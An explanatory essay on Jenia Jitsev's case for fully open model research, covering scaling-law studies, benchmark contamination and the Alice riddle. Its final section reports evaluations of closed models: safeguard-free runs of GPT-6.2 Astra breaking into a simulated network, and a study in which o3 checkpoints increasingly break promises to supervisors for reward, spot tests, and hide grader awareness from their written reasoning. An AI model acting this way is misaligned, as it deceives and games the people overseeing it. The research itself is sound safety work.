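# Jenia Jitsev's case for open, reproducible foundation-model research

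## What does Jitsev ask model developers to release, and why?

Jenia Jitsev is a machine-learning researcher at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, where they head the Scalable Learning and Multi-Purpose AI Lab. Jitsev worked on neuroscience at Jülich before moving to the supercomputing centre in 2017, according to *Jenia Jitsev*, a profile from the Helmholtz research association, to which Jülich belongs. LAION's *Team* page also lists them as a founder and the scientific lead of LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets and AI models. LAION is best known for LAION-5B, a set of 5.8 billion captioned images used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Some of Jitsev's recent work has come out through Open-Sci, a collective that describes itself as a spin-off of "LAION & friends".

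Most of this work concerns foundation models, which a developer trains once on large, broad data and people then use or adapt for many tasks. Jitsev argues that outsiders can check claims about such a model only if its developer publishes the training data, the training code and the weights, the numbers a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run or modify it. The complaint goes back to January 2021, when OpenAI announced DALL-E, a model that draws pictures from written descriptions, without releasing its code, weights or data. The LAION team told Falling Walls, a science foundation that gave LAION an award in 2023, that this spurred them to start on an open copy. Jitsev gives the same account in the Helmholtz interview *Artificial Intelligence for All!* (2023), saying they wanted scientists to have a model of this kind to study properly.

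### From raw data to a released model

A foundation model takes shape in stages, and a developer can publish or withhold the product of each.

The first item is the training data. A developer can publish the finished dataset, a recipe for it (sources, filters, proportions), or nothing. To build LAION-5B, LAION extracted images and their captions from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, then removed poorly matched pairs using CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image fits a text. Even a published dataset can decay. LAION distributes links to images, not the images themselves, and some links stop working, so two teams that download in different years will train on somewhat different data. When Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues downloaded a two-billion-pair portion of Re-LAION, the safety revision of LAION-5B, about 30% of the links were dead (*Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison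 of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, 2025, with Jitsev as last author).

The training code then feeds the data to the model in batches, adjusting the weights after each batch to reduce the model's error on a simple task. CLIP's task is to match images with captions, and a language model's is to predict the next piece of text. Mehdi Cherti, Jitsev's colleague at Jülich, told Helmholtz that even a comparatively small run quickly needs 300,000 GPU-hours, or over 34 years on a single graphics processor. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, the last of which holds the final weights. A chatbot is usually trained further on example conversations and ratings, and this stage has its own data and code.

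Finally, the developer evaluates the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems used to score and compare models. The evaluation code determines how the questions are worded, how many solved examples the model is given first and what counts as a correct answer. *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* (Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues, 2025), a post that Jitsev co-wrote, evaluates a family of small language models with ten solved examples on some benchmarks, five on another and none on the rest. Different choices could produce different scores from the same weights.

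The developer of a closed model withholds its weights, training data and training code. People use the model through an API, which lets them send inputs to the provider's servers and see only the outputs. An open-weight model has downloadable weights, whether or not its data and code are public. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, and training and evaluation code.

| What an outsider wants to do | API access | Open weights only | Fully open model |
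|---|---|---|---|
| Put questions to the model and score the answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep an unchanging copy for later tests | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect the model's internals or adapt it to a new task | Only as far as the provider allows | Yes | Yes |
| Search the training data for benchmark questions | No | No | Yes |
| Train the model again with one ingredient changed | No | No | Yes, with enough computing power |

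Researchers need a fixed copy of a model to be sure they can repeat an experiment. In *Open-source AI*, a 2023 article for the German technology site Heise, Hahn points out that providers can change a model's behaviour at will and without their customers' knowledge, so a finding made through an API in March may be about a model that no longer exists in June. Published checkpoints also let researchers see when in training an ability appeared without repeating the whole run.

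### What the texts ask for

The wording of Jitsev's standard varies from text to text. In April 2023 they signed LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, which urged legislators to distinguish, in the EU's AI Act, between closed models offered as a service and models released as open source. The letter spells out what it means by the latter: "open-source data, training source code, inference source code, and pre-trained models". (Inference code is the program that runs a finished model.)

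That list omits evaluation, which Jitsev includes in *Open foundation models*, the abstract of a September 2024 talk on scaling laws. These are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from the computation or data used to train it. Jitsev writes that the experiments behind them "critically depend" on open and reproducible pipelines, so developers must also publish their dataset composition and benchmark procedures. The abstract of another talk, *Open Foundation Models*, given in Freiburg, likewise calls open models and datasets essential for this research. The 2025 paper states the requirement most broadly: comparison by scaling law "relies crucially on the whole pipeline to be fully open", from dataset composition through training to evaluation. None of these texts requires developers to release intermediate checkpoints, though Jitsev and their co-authors publish their own.

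### The argument in steps

Each text supplies part of the reasoning. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. (Science) Other people must be able to check a scientific claim. In the 2023 interview Jitsev, speaking alone, objected that companies do not publish their results in a form that other scientists can reproduce, which makes it hard to tell whether the reported abilities exist.
2. (Science) To explain why one model beats another, a researcher needs control of data, code and computation. A higher score can come from a better algorithm, better data, more computation or some mixture, as Nezhurina and colleagues argue.
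3. (Science) Closed releases remove that control. Without the dataset, no outsider can train a rival method on the same material.
4. (Science) So the whole pipeline must be open, evaluation included.
5. (Safety) The same openness lets outsiders evaluate models and study their risks. Jitsev said in the interview that secrecy creates safety issues, because nobody can check independently how a company made a model or on what data. The letter they signed makes a similar case for outside audits.

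A result in the OPEN-SCI-REF post shows how much knowing the training data helps explain a model's scores. The team trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter design on three open datasets, for a trillion tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, the model trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ scored 0.50. The models trained on DCLM and FineWeb-Edu scored 0.24 and 0.26, about the same as guessing among four options. The three models scored much closer together on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a text, at 0.72, 0.70 and 0.67, so the MMLU gap doesn't necessarily mean that the first model had learned far more. The team knew that Nemotron-CC-HQ contains a large share of synthetic text resembling instructions, and they attribute its higher MMLU score to practice with the multiple-choice format. That is an inference,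 since the datasets differ in other ways, but anyone with the computing power can test it by removing those passages and training again.

No outsider can do the same for Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It scored 0.61 on MMLU in the same comparison, but the entry for its training dataset is only a dash. It is hard to tell from the weights how much of the 0.61 reflects knowledge and how much reflects familiarity with the format.

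So the scientific steps hold well for claims about causes but less well for claims in general. Anyone with API access can test whether a model gets 60% of a benchmark right without the training code, at least while the provider leaves the model unchanged. Nezhurina and colleagues limit themselves to comparing training methods and datasets, and there the conclusion is convincing. In their experiments, SigLIP showed no advantage over CLIP once both were trained on the same open data, although SigLIP's makers had presented it as an improvement. Jitsev's complaint in the interview covers reported findings of every kind, which is more than the argument about control can support.

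Publication is also not enough. The experiments for the 2025 paper used about 2.3 million GPU-hours, which would occupy all 4,000 graphics processors of JUWELS, the Jülich supercomputer, for about 24 days. Anyone is allowed to repeat the study, but very few have the computing power to do it. Jitsev has acknowledged this problem, and Hahn reports their view that governments must pay for large enough supercomputers because independent and transparent research in this field is otherwise impossible.

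LAION-5B does not quite meet the standard. The CLIP model used to filter it has public weights, but OpenAI never released its training data, so outsiders cannot trace how that data influenced what the filter kept. Jitsev told Helmholtz that performance dropped in later tests without the filter, but that more data might make up for the loss.

The safety step needs its own support, because the first four steps could all be true even if open release helped attackers more than researchers. In that case, a developer would have a good reason not to publish. Conversely, a regulator could inspect a company's data and code in confidence, which might serve safety but leave other scientists with nothing to reproduce.

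Jitsev's fullest statement on this point is *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open frontier models*, a viewpoint written with Christian Cyron, who directs an institute for materials modelling. They argue that a model's behaviour depends largely on its training data and methods, and that deducing it from the weights alone is "extremely difficult, if possible at all". If they are right, open weights are not enough for a risk assessment. But they add that only people who have built such models can understand them in the detail an assessment requires. This is a reason for Europe to train its own models, whether or not it releases them. They argue for an open training pipeline for a different reason, which is that public research cannot otherwise study how such models come about.

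### How current releases measure up

Most models that people call open fall well short of Jitsev's standard. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026. Its report, *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), found that none includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's AI definition asks for. The Initiative is the non-profit that also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Its AI definition is milder than Jitsev's standard because it does not require the full training dataset. Mozilla explained in a post on the definition that sharing a full dataset can be difficult in practice.

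A model's licence can hide the fact that its developer has not released everything. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry a licence the Initiative approves, but cautions that they do not necessarily meet its definition of open source AI. A licence governs what people may do with the files they receive, but does not oblige the developer to release any others.

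Users don't seem to mind getting only the weights, either. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, by Mozilla's count. A company needs only the weights to run a model on its own machines or adapt it to its own documents. The missing data and training code matter mainly to people who want to find out why the model behaves as it does, and those people are a small part of the market.

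Some developers do release everything. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and training code. The American non-profit Ai2 does the same for its Olmo models and adds checkpoints, evaluations and documentation. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists outside studies that drew on this material. In one, a team from Arb Research and several universities drew on the data and saved checkpoints of Olmo 3 to show that a model can seem to improve more than it has when its training text includes benchmark questions in paraphrase. Ai2 is describing its own products, but the example supports its point, because someone with only the weights could not have searched the training data for the paraphrases.

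Jitsev's collaborators have done this on a small scale. The OPEN-SCI-REF release includes every intermediate checkpoint, the training logs and the code for models of 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters, trained on eight public datasets. Nezhurina and colleagues offer the models as reference points for other people's experiments and warn against treating them as competitors to the best models of similar size, which used substantially more computation and extra data for mathematics and code.

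## What can researchers learn when data, code and weights are all open?

Jitsev's group has used fully open models mainly to compare training methods and datasets. Its experiments show that the method with the best benchmark score can change with the amount of computation used in training. A fair comparison therefore takes many runs that differ only in the method at each amount of computation, rather than the usual single run per method.

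### Scaling laws for CLIP

Most of this work concerns CLIP, a model with two parts. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a caption. Training uses large batches of image-caption pairs and adjusts the weights so that each image's list is similar to its own caption's list and dissimilar to those of the other captions in the batch.

A trained CLIP can sort photographs into categories without having seen labelled examples of them. The user writes a caption for each category, and the program picks the caption whose list of numbers is closest to the image's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification and usually test it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Another common test, retrieval, checks whether the right image is among the five closest to a given caption.

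*Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) presented the first reproducible scaling laws for CLIP. Jitsev was one of its two senior authors. The team trained models of five sizes on 80 million, 400 million or 2.3 billion pairs from LAION's datasets, using up to 1,520 GPUs at once. Error fell steadily as model size, data and training length grew together, but increasing only one often helped little. For the smaller models, the increase to 2.3 billion pairs made no difference when they trained on 3 or 13 billion samples (counting repeats) and helped only at 34 billion.

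Those three training lengths were also the study's weakness. They provided few points for fitting a curve, and the longest runs repeated the same data many times.

### CLIP against MaMMUT

Jitsev and Mehdi Cherti led a 2025 study intended to fix this. It compares CLIP with MaMMUT, a Google design that is trained both to match images with captions and to write the captions word by word. The extra task requires more computation. In the L/14 size, MaMMUT takes about 203 GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations) per image-caption pair, against 169 for CLIP, so the two have to be compared at equal computation rather than equal numbers of images.

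Nezhurina and colleagues used 15 model configurations (five sizes, each with three ways of cutting the image into patches) and 11 training lengths, from 1.28 million to 3.07 billion samples. They trained on three open datasets of about 1.4 billion pairs each: DataComp, Re-LAION and DFN, the last with shorter runs only. For each run they also searched for good training settings, because a badly tuned small model would distort the curve. They then took the lowest error at each level of computation and fitted this formula:

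L(C) = A(C + B)⁻ᵃ + E

L is the share of ImageNet photographs that the model labels wrongly, and C is the total computation in GFLOPs. E is the error that would remain with unlimited computation. More computation can remove the rest of the error, with A setting its size and a setting how fast it shrinks. B is below 20 for both models and makes no difference at the billions of GFLOPs considered here.

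For models trained on DataComp, the fitted values were A = 57.862, a = 0.227 and E = 0.111 for CLIP, and A = 79.970, a = 0.233 and E = 0.076 for MaMMUT. At 10¹⁰ GFLOPs, CLIP's removable error is 57.862 × (10¹⁰)^(−0.227), or 0.311. Adding the floor, E, gives a total error of 0.422.

| Computation (GFLOPs) | CLIP: removable error + floor | MaMMUT: removable error + floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 0.311 + 0.111 = 0.42 | 0.374 + 0.076 = 0.45 |
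| 10¹¹ | 0.184 + 0.111 = 0.30 | 0.219 + 0.076 = 0.30 |
| 2.14 × 10¹² | 0.092 + 0.111 = 0.20 | 0.107 + 0.076 = 0.18 |

A team that compared the two at 10¹⁰ GFLOPs would choose CLIP, which is the worse model for any large project. The curves crossed between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ GFLOPs on all three datasets, for both retrieval and classification.

To test the curves, the team fitted them only to runs below 5 × 10¹¹ GFLOPs and predicted the results of four larger ones. No prediction was off by more than 0.7 percentage points, and three of the four results fell inside the stated 95% intervals. With a lower cut-off of 2.5 × 10¹¹, the errors reached 1.4 points and four of six results fell outside the intervals. The predictions are good, but the intervals are too narrow. MaMMUT's advantage also appears in the measured results of the held-out runs, where it reached 78.4% accuracy with little more than half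 the computation that CLIP needed for the same score.

I would be more careful about much larger models.

At 2.14 × 10¹², the table still shows a larger removable error for MaMMUT than for CLIP, so MaMMUT's predicted lead comes entirely from its lower floor. That floor is an estimate from the bend in the curve, not a measurement, and it depends on the training schedule. When the team kept the learning rate (how strongly each batch changes the weights) constant instead of lowering it during the run, CLIP had the lower estimated floor, at 0.121 compared with 0.198 for MaMMUT. On those curves, MaMMUT still overtakes CLIP between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹, but CLIP would take the lead again near 10¹³.

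### The missing 1.7 points

The team then trained a MaMMUT L/14 on 12.8 billion samples from DataComp and released it as openMaMMUT-L/14. The curve predicted an ImageNet accuracy of 82.0%, with an interval of 81.5% to 82.6%, but the model reached 80.3%.

Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the shortfall to repeated data. DataComp has 1.4 billion pairs, so the model saw each one about nine times, while the runs used to fit the curve repeated their data less than three times. Other researchers had already found that models learn less from repeated examples than from fresh ones. Anyone can follow this explanation because the dataset and the length of the run are public. With a closed model, an outsider would see a disappointing score but could not count the repeats.

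This is still only an inference. A CLIP model trained for DataComp with the same size, number of samples and ninefold repetition scored 79.2%, only 0.4 points below the prediction from the CLIP curve. For the inference to hold, repetition would have to hurt MaMMUT about four times as much. That is possible because MaMMUT also learns to write the captions and might memorise them, but the estimated floor could equally be too low. Researchers could test this with fairly little compute by training on a subset of about 340 million pairs, repeated nine times, and comparing the result with the existing run of 3.07 billion samples.

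### Checking other people's claims

SigLIP, another Google design, changes how the training code calculates CLIP's error. CLIP is trained to pick the right caption out of the whole batch, whereas SigLIP is trained to classify each image-caption pair separately as right or wrong. Google reported an improvement using WebLI, a dataset it has not released. One released SigLIP model scores 80.4% on ImageNet, against 79.2% for the DataComp CLIP model, but it was trained on 40 billion samples, about three times as many, and at a slightly higher image resolution. Those two scores therefore can't show how much the new calculation contributed.

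When Nezhurina and colleagues trained both CLIP and SigLIP on DataComp, SigLIP lost its advantage and may even have improved more slowly than CLIP. They tested this on one dataset, so SigLIP could still do better on WebLI, but only Google can check that.

OpenAI released the weights of its original CLIP but not the training data, a set of 400 million image-text pairs called WIT-400M. Cherti and colleagues could still score three versions of the model and plot them beside their own. According to the fitted curves, ten times the computation cut classification error by about 31% for OpenAI's models and 22% for those trained on LAION data. It cut retrieval error on MS-COCO, a set of captioned photographs, by 11% for OpenAI's models and 17% for the LAION models. Three models are weak evidence for a curve, but the 2025 study found the same pattern with much denser measurements on Re-LAION. It also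 found that DataComp matches WIT-400M on classification and beats it on retrieval.

So outsiders could compare a closed dataset with open ones, because they had the weights and knew roughly how much computation went into each model, but they could not explain the difference. Cherti and colleagues suspect the data caused it, since the model designs were identical and altering the batch size changed their own results by only 0.2% to 0.5%. But they cannot look through WIT-400M to see what it has more of, train a model on it, or search it for copies of the test images. They did run that search on LAION's data and found little or no overlap.

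Openness also lets researchers find weak points in the group's own conclusions. Nezhurina and colleagues list among their main findings that DFN outperforms the other two datasets. But DFN's makers chose its pairs with a filtering model they had tuned on ImageNet and MS-COCO, the same two benchmarks on which DFN then came first. Nezhurina's team mentions the tuning in a note to a results table but doesn't discount the ranking because of it.

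### A dispute between two scaling laws

Jitsev also worked on a disagreement between OpenAI and DeepMind over how to divide training computation between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the best model size grows as computation to the power 0.88. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the exponent at 0.5. With ten times the computation, OpenAI's rule gives a model 7.6 times as large trained on only 1.3 times as much text, while DeepMind's gives 3.2 times as much of each. OpenAI's rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

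Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, with Jitsev as third author, traced the disagreement through more than 900 training runs. They first recreated the OpenAI result on RefinedWeb, a public dataset, and got an exponent of 0.84. Then they corrected one thing at a time:

1. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the cost of the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into word predictions. This understated the computation by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Counting it brought the exponent down to 0.71.
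2. The warm-up, an opening phase in which the learning rate gradually rises, was so long that small models spent most of their useful training in it. Shortening it gave 0.60.
3. All model sizes had used the same batch size and learning rate. Tuning these and one other setting for each size gave 0.50, in agreement with DeepMind.

DeepMind's team had suspected a different cause: how the learning rate declines towards the end of training. Correcting that moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final result was obtained without lowering the learning rate during training.

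This is a strong example of reproduction but weaker evidence for Jitsev's full standard, because Porian and colleagues did not have either company's training data. They used similar public datasets, and needed only a detailed description of the method from each company, which both had published. The original code and logs might have saved them many of the 900 runs.

### Baselines for language models

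Nezhurina and colleagues trained the open-sci-ref language models in four sizes on different datasets, using 50 billion and 300 billion tokens, and also 1 trillion for the three best datasets. Nemotron-CC-HQ ranked first, followed by DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, and the order of the leading datasets stayed the same from the smallest models to the largest.

A revised release, open-sci-ref-0.02, covers nine datasets instead of eight, and one of the new ones, MixtureVitae, does not fit the pattern. Jitsev helped build it, mainly from permissively licensed text. It is near the bottom at 130 million parameters but comes within 0.01 of FineWeb-Edu's average score at 1.7 billion, so a researcher who tested it only on the smallest model would probably have rejected it.

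The revision also changes the MMLU comparison. Previously, only the model trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ scored clearly above chance. The new scores are 0.52 for Nemotron-CC-HQ, 0.40 for DCLM and 0.32 for FineWeb-Edu. Exposure to the question format during training may still help, but a model of this size can evidently score above chance without Nemotron-CC-HQ.

Comparisons with models from outside the project are less reliable. EuroLLM-1.7B, a multilingual European model, scored lower on average than an open-sci-ref model that used about a thirteenth of the computation. In the 2025 release post, Nezhurina and colleagues took this as evidence that mixing languages can badly weaken a model. In the revised paper, they instead say that EuroLLM differs in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of language.

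LAION has since extended the approach to sound. *LAION-Audio-XL* (2026) describes a corpus of 365 million audio-text pairs, selected from 1.48 billion recordings, and a family of models trained on it. LAION's *News & releases* page lists Jitsev among the authors.

### Dead links, GPU-hours and small models

Open data can disappear when a dataset relies on links. Some links in Re-LAION (the version of its dataset that LAION issued after removing links to suspected illegal material) were dead, as were about 30% of those in DFN. LAION's newer video dataset has a similar weakness. LAION collected links to the videos, and 97.1% of those it downloaded came from YouTube, so one company's decisions could make most of the dataset unavailable.

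The CLIP results suggest that broad conclusions can hold despite such losses. Re-LAION ranked the same against WIT-400M as the fuller LAION data had three years earlier. The released checkpoints will remain available for testing even if the images disappear. An exact reproduction, however, needs the same images, and a list of links can't guarantee that they will still be available.

The compute required is the harder problem. The 2025 study used 2.27 million GPU-hours, about 64 times as many as the team then used to train openMaMMUT-L/14. Nezhurina and colleagues say that a constant learning rate reduces the compute needed to derive a scaling law by 98%, but their table of GPU-hours shows a reduction of about 64% on DataComp.

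Because the team published its raw results and intermediate checkpoints, other researchers can refit the curves or run new tests without training anything. Smaller training experiments are also feasible. The open-sci-ref run that used the least compute took 158 GPU-hours, or less than two hours on 84 GPUs. A research group could train the same small model on its own dataset and compare the results directly.

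For full reproductions, Jitsev has called for publicly funded supercomputers. In 2023, LAION petitioned for a public research facility with 100,000 accelerators, the chips used to train models. In principle, that many could complete 2.27 million GPU-hours of work in a day. These studies already used public machines in Germany and Italy, so the proposal would expand an existing kind of resource. It would help with the cost of repeating open research, though it would not give anyone access to a company's training data.

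More computing power would also help with the last objection, that studying small open models may teach researchers little about the most capable ones. The largest open-sci-ref run used about 10²² operations. Chinchilla, the model DeepMind trained to test its scaling law in 2022, used 58 times as many, and today's leading models use far more than that. Scaling laws are meant to predict performance across such gaps, but the held-out tests for CLIP and MaMMUT went less than six times beyond the fitted data. Porian and colleagues add that most of the abilities people care about do not appear at all in models as small as theirs.

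The open-sci-ref benchmarks mostly test understanding of English text. They don't cover code, mathematical reasoning, long documents, safety, or how behaviour changes with the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

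## What can outsiders establish about a closed model?

Jitsev's own work provides some of the best evidence that outsiders can independently evaluate closed models. With three colleagues, Jitsev put a children's riddle to the leading closed models, using only API access. Several failed it in ways one would not expect from their high benchmark scores. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, on which Jitsev is last author.

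### A riddle about Alice's sisters

Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. The team called this the "Alice in Wonderland" problem and wrote four variations, with M set to 6, 2, 4 and 1.

The team tested each variation with three kinds of prompt. STANDARD asked for a solution with the answer in a set format, THINKING added an instruction to think carefully, and RESTRICTED allowed only the final number. The team ran at least 30 trials for each combination of model, variation and prompt.

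The team ran 60 trials per variation on GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613). The model was almost never right when Alice had four sisters and almost always right when she had one, whichever prompt the team used. Chance can't explain a gap that large, since the standard error of a success rate over 60 trials is at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or about 6.5 percentage points. GPT-4's 48% average across the variations obscures this difference and makes the model look unsure of the answer.

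The usual mistake was to count Alice's sisters and leave out Alice, so asking a model many times and taking the most common answer doesn't help on the hard variations.

The team also needed to rule out duller explanations, such as trouble with family words or with addition. They kept the first sentence of the riddle and changed the question:

- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? (N)
- How many siblings does Alice have? (N + M)
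- How many girls are there in total? (M + 1)

Models that scored close to zero on the riddle did well on all three controls. The last control is the most informative because its answer is the same number as the riddle's. The models could evidently do the arithmetic but often failed to identify it as what the riddle required.

This is still a narrow test, and Nezhurina and colleagues say that the lack of variety in their problems is a key limitation. The variations may also differ in more than their numbers. An earlier preprint lists four variations of a related problem about friends, and two of them mention the female friends first while the other two mention the male friends first. A robust model should handle either order, so the failures are real, but the change in numbers may not have caused them.

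API access was enough here because the claim being tested was general. If a company presents its model as a reliable reasoner, one simple problem that the model consistently gets wrong counts against that claim, and researchers can find such a problem without the weights. The team also published its code and the raw responses, so others can check the scoring.

Once OpenAI stops serving the tested version of GPT-4, outsiders can no longer repeat the test and can study only the saved responses.

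### How the claim shrank

The first preprint, from 2024, had "complete reasoning breakdown" in its title and said the failure affected all leading models. A workshop version from the same year, *Alice in Wonderland*, changed the title's wording to "severe generalization and basic reasoning deficits" but kept "dramatic breakdown" in its abstract. The version published in January 2026 reports a deficit in "most" leading models and clearly better results from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

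The retreat was justified, because "complete" poorly described results in which GPT-4o, the best of the conventional models, was right 59% of the time. The published version also shows how unevenly the newer models performed by comparing scores on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, with scores on AIW Friends, which replaces Alice's brothers and sisters with male and female friends who all know one another.

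| Model | MATH-500 | AIW Friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 95% | 54% |
| o1-mini | 90% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 94% | 0.3% |

The bottom row is odd because a model that guessed a small number at random would be right more than 0.3% of the time. This model was probably making the same mistake on almost every trial, which is a serious fault but a different one from being generally bad at reasoning.

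Two closed OpenAI models, o1-preview and o3-mini, averaged above 70% on the harder problems, and their scores changed little from one variation of a problem to another. The paper's introduction nevertheless lists o3-mini among the models with strong fluctuations. The newest closed model in the study is o3-mini, from early 2025, so the scores don't show how well GPT-6.2 Astra or its competitors would do. The method is still useful, because anyone can write a new riddle, vary it and send it to a current model.

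### Did the riddle leak?

If benchmark questions end up in a model's training data, the model can score well by recalling answers. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why models did well on hard benchmarks but badly on the Alice problem.

Their main example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, a month after the riddle became public. It solved nearly all variations of the original riddle and did equally well when Bob replaced Alice. But it did much worse on AIW Ext, a similar problem the team had not yet published, which features both Alice and Bob.

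To test whether leakage could produce this pattern, the team further trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that had scored close to zero on the riddle, using examples of the riddle. Its score rose to nearly 100% on most variations of the original, and it also did well on the Bob version, but it still failed on AIW Ext.

The experiment shows that leakage is a possible cause, but doesn't establish that it was the cause for Claude. A month is a short time for a new puzzle to get into a model about to be released, though it could have entered in the last stages of training. In the team's own results, Claude 3 Opus, which was released before the riddle, got about half of the original trials right and also broke down on AIW Ext. So a model can do much worse on AIW Ext than on the original without having seen either.

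Only Anthropic can settle the question, by searching Claude's training data for the riddle. Outsiders could run that kind of search on Olmo 3's training data, but not on Claude's.

Nezhurina and colleagues take a closed model's poor performance on the riddle as a sign of poor generalisation, but when one does well, as o1-preview did, they add that contamination "can't be entirely ruled out". Each statement is reasonable on its own, but together they mean that no score could count as clear evidence of good reasoning in a model with secret training data. This secrecy also hurts the developer, which can't easily prove that a good result is genuine.

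Publishing the weights alone would not remove the doubt about whether a model had memorized benchmark answers, and that doubt remains for Qwen2.5's MMLU score. New problems help more. When testing the reasoning models, the team left out the two versions of the problem most likely to have leaked and used three others. This protects a new test, at least for a while, but it can't show how much of an old benchmark score came from memory.

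### Testing by invitation

The stronger case against Jitsev's claim comes from outsiders who get more than ordinary API access. The UK government's AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its report on AI trends. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) presents its latest results. The institute asked OpenAI's models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, to break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy.

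An ordinary customer couldn't have run this test. If a public model refuses to attack a network, the customer learns that the safeguards worked that time, but not whether the model could have succeeded without them. A government needs to know the latter to judge what would happen if someone bypassed the safeguards.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on none. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network, that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, and that nobody had planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute tested a pre-release version of the model from 10 to 13 November, before the public had access.

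The AI Security Institute can also compare developers' models. It reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an earlier and easier network in three of ten attempts. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute says it expects to test models from other labs.

### Looking inside a training run

A second kind of privileged access concerns what a model learned to aim for, which is even harder to establish from outside. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI examined checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The researchers wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its developers intended or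 whatever it expected the grader to reward.

As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two produce identical outputs, and no amount of ordinary testing will tell them apart. So the researchers set them against each other:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
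2. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor, and counted how often each copy broke it.

The difference between the copies shows how much the model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader. At an early checkpoint, the copies broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time, a gap of 16 points. At a late checkpoint, they broke it 87% and 9% of the time, a gap of 78 points. Each rate is based on about 300 trials.

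Both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise far less often than the same checkpoint did before it read any documents, probably because all the documents discuss honesty. The early model was therefore less honest than 40% and 24% suggest. The finding is that the gap grew, which fits a wider trend across 14 coding evaluations, although that trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. These checkpoints also had no safety training, so the numbers measure what reinforcement learning did to the model, not how the o3 that customers used would behave.

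The researchers decided against doing this through an API by telling the model in the prompt what the grader rewards. A capable model may not believe the prompt, or may treat it as a test and give the answer that a tester would like to see. The researchers give an example of GPT-5.5 doing the latter. They also cite a case from Anthropic that no conversation with the model could reveal. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader it never mentioned in its written reasoning.

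Safety research on closed models continues, and it has produced findings that no outsider could have made with API access. It is less clear whether this research counts as independent. OpenAI employees helped write the o3 paper, so it is a collaboration with the developer rather than an outside check.

### Permission, law and repetition

Jitsev's best reply is that all of this depends on the developer's consent. OpenAI gave the institute four days of access to a model without safeguards and let Apollo work on its checkpoints. It could have refused either request, and outsiders can't tell how many such requests companies turn down.

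OpenAI's consent doesn't seem to have led to favorable results. One finding was that more training made o3 more likely to break promises for reward. The Zero Energy result did support the "Critical" cyber rating that OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra, but it was also unflattering.

Repeating the work is the bigger problem. A misconfiguration in Zero Energy gave the models more initial access than the institute had planned. Normally another group could fix the mistake and rerun the experiment, but here it would need the institute's network and OpenAI's unguarded model, and only the institute has had both. The o3 study has the same weakness, but Højmark and colleagues also applied their method to versions of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 points on average, against 33 for the unmodified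 model. Other researchers can download gpt-oss-120b and try the method themselves, even if they can't check what happened to o3.

Anyone could also look for the same growth in reward-seeking in Olmo's public checkpoints, and others could check the result. But that result wouldn't establish what happens in a closed model. A smaller model might show no effect simply because it knows too little about its own training to anticipate a grader.

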